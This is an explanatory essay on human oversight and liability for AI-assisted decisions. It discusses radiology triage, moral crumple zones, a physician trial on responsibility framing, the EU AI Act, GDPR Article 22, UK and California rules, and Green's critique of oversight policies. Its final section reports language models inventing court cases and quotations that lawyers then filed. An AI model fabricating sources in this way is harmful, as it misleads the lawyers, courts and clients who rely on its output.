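One solution is to have an expert check each result and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this in a footnote, arguing that the system was meant for places with no experienced pathologist, and that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available wherever it was used. This is a good argument for a remote clinic but a poor one for a city hospital, which has radiologists and buys software to save their time. The more carefully the radiologists check the results, the less time the software saves.

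Matthias also gives too little weight to what people know about a machine's error rate. He says a statistic can't settle who is responsible because it doesn't guarantee that the machine will avoid mistakes. But people are often responsible for risks they knowingly take. A driver who speeds through a village is responsible for hitting a child, even though he didn't know which child would step into the road. A hospital that knows its software misses one bleed in 50, and uses it without any other check, has chosen that risk for its patients. The choice may be a good one if its radiologists missed more, but the hospital can still explain and defend it.

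### When the overseer takes the blame

Naming a responsible person can also hide who had control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human overseer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that an overseer with little control can end up protecting the technology's reputation by taking the blame when the technology fails.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators were misled by the readings they did have, thought there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Yet newspapers mostly blamed human error. A presidential commission found deep faults in the plant's management but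 still wrote that the equipment was good enough "except for human failures".

The crash of Air France Flight 447 also had causes outside the cockpit. Airbus knew that ice could block the speed sensors on that model and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish points out that American regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

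An overseer can deserve some blame and still take far too much of it, as happened in Elish's most recent case, the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's set-up had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking. Before investigators had reported this, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber.

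These are a few well-known accidents, so they don't show how often overseers are unfairly blamed. Elish also writes about public perceptions, not legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because the technicians had no way to see that it had malfunctioned and partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. A radiologist who signs a report that misses a bleed is in a worse position than those technicians, because the scan was on the screen and anyone who looks at it afterwards, knowing there was a bleed, can find it.

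### What a person needs to answer fairly

A signature makes somebody easy to find. Whether it is fair to blame them depends on the time, information and authority they had.

Suppose a radiologist must sign 200 drafts in an eight-hour shift, or one every 2.4 minutes. If a proper reading takes ten minutes, the radiologist has time for only 48. A missed bleed among the other 152 is mainly the result of a staffing decision, and the threat of punishment can't give the radiologist more time. If the hospital plants known errors and finds that careful radiologists catch only 40% of faint bleeds at this pace, missing one is not evidence of carelessness.

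The radiologist also needs information that doesn't come from the AI, such as the scan itself and the patient's history. It helps to know what kinds of mistakes the software makes and to find out later which signed reports were wrong. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that people develop the judgement for oversight by working with others. If a confident AI answer replaces a conversation with a colleague, the reviewer loses a chance to learn why the AI's answer might be wrong. Banks gives reasons to expect this but doesn't measure its effect on oversight.

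Authority means being able to reject the AI's answer without being penalised for it. An employer can undermine that authority by giving reviewers an override button and then ranking them by the number of cases they clear. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that new rules require someone who can override the system, while workplaces penalise that person. This is an opinion piece, but any workplace can easily check the complaint by comparing the targets and reviews of people who override often with those of people who rarely do.

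One argument for naming a responsible person doesn't depend on blame. Someone who could not have prevented an error can still find out what happened, tell the patient, and get the fault corrected. That person needs access to records and the power to demand changes, but doesn't need to have read the scan.

### Making the company pay

Liability could fall on the organisation instead. Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes, and manufacturers for injuries caused by defective products, even if no individual manager was at fault. The patient can then receive compensation without anyone first deciding whether a tired radiologist was careless. This also puts the cost on organisations that can reduce errors. A hospital can hire more radiologists or send them fewer drafts, and a software company can retrain its model.

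The hospital and the software company control different things, so it makes sense for both to be liable. Shared liability gives the hospital more reason to test the software on its own patients and the company more reason to report faults it discovers after the sale.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume this in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, so it doesn't compensate someone for being wrongly refused a loan or a job.

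A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some other claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it. Wilson and colleagues report a criticism that the proposal left out systems in which a human played a role. Such an exclusion would have given companies a reason to describe their systems as having a human in the loop, however little that person did.

Company liability has limits too. A firm may treat compensation as an ordinary business expense, and it can go bankrupt or exclude liability in its contracts. Payment also doesn't satisfy people who think a defendant should be judged only by someone who can be judged in turn. If the law excuses the individual professional, as Utah's waiver partly does for doctors who allow AI renewals under their names, it needs to ensure that someone else can be made to pay.

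### A trial of four ways to share responsibility

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about responsibility with little evidence on how it affects the person making the decision. Liu and Wu tested this in an online experiment with 96 licensed physicians (*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, 2026).

Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. After giving an initial diagnosis, the physician saw ChatGPT's (GPT-5.2) diagnosis and reasons, and could change their own if the two differed. One group received no instructions about responsibility. The others read a statement about how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers, and saw a matching prompt before confirming an answer. One statement gave the physician full responsibility and another divided it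 equally. Under the "dynamic" arrangement, reminders about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and smaller is better. The dynamic group got about one more case in ten right than the group with no instructions (95% confidence interval, 4 to 21 percentage points). Physicians who shared responsibility equally had a much larger gap. They also got fewer diagnoses right than the group with no instructions, but that difference could be due to chance.

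Giving physicians full responsibility made no measurable difference. This is some evidence against the idea that making doctors answer for AI's mistakes will help them catch more, but with only 24 physicians in each group, the true effect could be anything from nine points worse to ten points better. The physicians also faced no real liability, and a doctor might respond differently to the prospect of losing a licence than to a statement on a website.

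Researchers should replicate the dynamic arrangement's success before hospitals rely on it. Physicians in the dynamic and equal groups started with similar accuracy and changed their diagnoses about equally often, yet their final accuracy differed by 22 points. The dynamic group must have been much better at choosing which diagnoses to change, and it is hard to see why a reminder would have such a large effect. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians feel less responsible, but they didn't measure this. They also don't report how accurate ChatGPT was by itself, so we can't tell from the trial whether any group was more accurate than ChatGPT alone.

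The paper's group sizes are also puzzling. It describes simple randomisation of 105 physicians, nine of whom were then excluded for failing attention checks. That left exactly 24 in each group, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

If the result holds up, it supports reminding people of their responsibility when they and the AI disagree. But this doesn't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because they agree and no reminder appears.

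### What the EU's AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act has the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. The table summarises the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended up to July 2026.

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. |
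| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. |
| 3 | Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The maker builds in the measures, specifies them for the organisation using the system, or both. |
| 4(a) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults. |
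| 4(b) | They must be able to remain aware of automation bias. |
| 4(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly. |
| 4(d) | They must be able to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. |
| 4(e) | They must be able to intervene or stop the system safely. |
| 5 | If a system identifies someone remotely, for example by face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control or asylum. |

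Everything in paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Except for the matches in paragraph 5, Article 14 doesn't require a person to examine every case. A company could comply with a human on the loop, and perhaps in some settings with people who mostly supervise in bulk, if they can still intervene. The requirement for two people also has an exception that covers many of the most likely uses of facial recognition.

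Article 14 mainly governs how the maker designs the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. That support could include enough time, but neither article sets a minimum time per case.

The weakest part of Article 14 is paragraph 4(b), because people can know about a bias without being able to resist it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were warned that their AI might discriminate and still didn't correct for it. The strongest part is the word "effectively" in paragraph 1, which a regulator could read as requiring evidence that overseers catch errors, although that requirement isn't explicit.

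None of this applies yet. The requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already come under EU safety law

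One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

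There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must provide suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

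The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. If a bank employee glances at an automated refusal and clicks "confirm", the bank can argue that a human made the decision. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture isn't enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. But the applicant usually can't see what the employee did. Wilson and colleagues expect most uses of AI to fall outside Article 22 because a human has some part in them.

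The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score predicting how likely they were to repay. When the applicant asked how it had produced the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

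The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. If the court had ruled otherwise, neither company would have had to explain the decision properly, because SCHUFA would have said that it hadn't decided anything, and the lender didn't know how the score had been calculated.

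Under the judgment, then, a score's influence counts as well as who made the final decision. That would matter for a hospital or employer that buys scores from an outside company and nearly always follows them. But the judgment doesn't define "strongly", so a score that changes one decision in twenty may not qualify. Article 22 also stops applying if a human really considers each case, even when that human makes the results worse.

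### The United Kingdom relaxes its version

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept Article 22's prohibition on most significant automated decisions, along with its exceptions, in its own law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a rule that generally allows such decisions, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

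The Act also defines solely automated decisions more clearly, as those with no "meaningful human involvement". When judging this, organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated predictions about a person. The Act doesn't fully define "meaningful", and ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement qualify.

A British lender can therefore let software refuse most loans and offer human review only to those who ask. This gives up routine review but could make the remaining review better. The person who handles a complaint has a reason to look closely, and may learn something that wasn't in the software's data, such as that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. But the change helps only people who realise something is wrong and have the time to complain.

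### California reserves medical refusals for clinicians

California's rule is stricter but much narrower. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software used by health insurers may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

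The law restricts refusals but lets insurers automate approvals. This is a sensible use of human review because a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. The American Medical Association wants a similar rule for insurers everywhere.

However, a rule that only doctors may refuse coverage can lead to very quick refusals. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting. Even a qualified doctor can't consider a patient's history at that speed. California's law seems to prohibit such refusals, but it sets no minimum review time, so inspectors would have to examine records to find them.

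The four sets of rules ask for different things:

| Rule | Must a person be present? | Must that person be competent? | Must that person influence the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | While the system is in use, but not for every case | Yes | They must be able to, but need not show that they do |
| GDPR, Article 22 | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions | The article doesn't say, but regulators expect it | Yes, if the organisation claims that the decision isn't solely automated |
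| UK Act of 2025 | On request, after a significant automated decision | The Act doesn't set a standard | Yes, if the organisation claims that the decision isn't solely automated |
| California's SB 1120 | For every refusal, delay or change on grounds of medical necessity | Yes, in the clinical issue | Yes, the professional must make the decision |

None of them requires an organisation to prove that adding the person makes decisions more accurate.

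### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, focused on that omission in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by computers, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others called for meaningful human involvement. All of them relied on people to oversee algorithms well, but Green argued that the evidence suggests they can't. People often can't tell which of an algorithm's predictions are wrong, and may add their own biases when they overrule it.

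Green also argues that these policies do harm by making bad systems look acceptable. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that wrongly flags many honest claimants for fraud. The public might reject the software if the agency proposed using it without human review. If the agency promises that an official will review each flag, the objections seem less urgent, and the agency can blame the official when the software harms somebody. In a passage quoted by Wilson and colleagues, Green calls this "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

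Green wants institutions to take on more of the oversight now assigned to individuals. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need evidence that such oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. For the welfare software, the agency might have to test whether its own officials, with their normal caseloads, can tell honest claimants from dishonest ones after seeing the software's flag.

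This is a better test than checking whether a person is present, and hospitals and companies could apply it too. Green's evidence predates today's language models, but the newer experiments still show people missing many AI errors. The main difficulty is that an agency that wants to buy a system has an interest in passing its own test, and the public may lack the expertise to challenge it. The test also has to apply to existing practice. If officials make more mistakes without the software, a long approval process leaves claimants with the worse system while they wait.

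Defenders of human oversight can reply that even a weak reviewer gives people someone to appeal to. An appeal differs from routine approval because the person affected points out the problem and may supply new facts. The reviewer then doesn't have to find a rare error among thousands of correct decisions.

American health insurance shows both the value and the limits of appeals. According to the health research organisation KFF, insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme for older and disabled people fully or partly denied about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones they reconsidered. So of every 1,000 denials, about 96 were fully or partly reversed and 883 went unchallenged. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so we can't assume that most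 of the other 883 were mistakes. These figures cover all denials, whether or not software played a part.

The reply therefore supports a right to appeal, but not having someone approve every decision beforehand. A government could give claimants a well-staffed appeals office and still adopt Green's test. An appeals office also can't help somebody who never learns of a decision, such as a job applicant whom hiring software left off a shortlist.

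### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Courts already enforce one duty to check AI's work. When lawyers sign a filing in an American federal court, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. Language models sometimes invent court cases, with convincing names and quotations, and lawyers who submit them have broken this rule even if they did not know the cases were false.

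The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited fake cases generated by ChatGPT, then stood by them when the court asked about them. In June 2023 a judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Courts have good reason to hold the lawyer responsible for fabricated citations. The lawyer has access to the databases, can look up citations in a few minutes, and can delete any that don't exist. This takes no special skill at spotting AI errors. A radiologist who misses a faint bleed at the end of a long shift has a much better excuse.

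Yet lawyers keep failing to check. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It grew from a few dozen decisions at the end of 2024 to more than 500 by the end of 2025. Many concern people without a lawyer, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, but lawyers account for a large share.

Judges have responded with tougher penalties. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had not deterred others. That September a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were invented. The court refused to award legal costs to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't noticed the fake quotations either.

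The early fines may have been too small to change behaviour. If checking a brief takes an hour that costs $400, and a lawyer expects a 5% chance of being caught with an invented case, a $5,000 fine has an expected cost of $250, so skipping the check looks cheaper. The risk of losing the client or being suspended would change that calculation. But many of these lawyers probably never made the calculation, because they trusted the software or were in a hurry, and a larger fine does little to deter someone who doesn't think there is anything to check.

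The count could be rising even if sanctions are working, because far more lawyers use AI than in 2023, and judges and opponents now know what to look for. If there were twenty times as many AI-assisted briefs but only ten times as many containing invented cases, the rate would have halved. The database shows that the threat of punishment hasn't stopped the problem, but nobody has a reliable count of AI-assisted briefs, so it can't show whether the threat has reduced the rate.

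Courts could catch most invented cases without relying on deterrence if software looked up every citation when a brief arrived. Lawyers would still have to read the real cases to make sure they support the argument. A judge is less likely to notice when a lawyer skips that check than when a lawyer cites an invented case, because the real case will be in the database.
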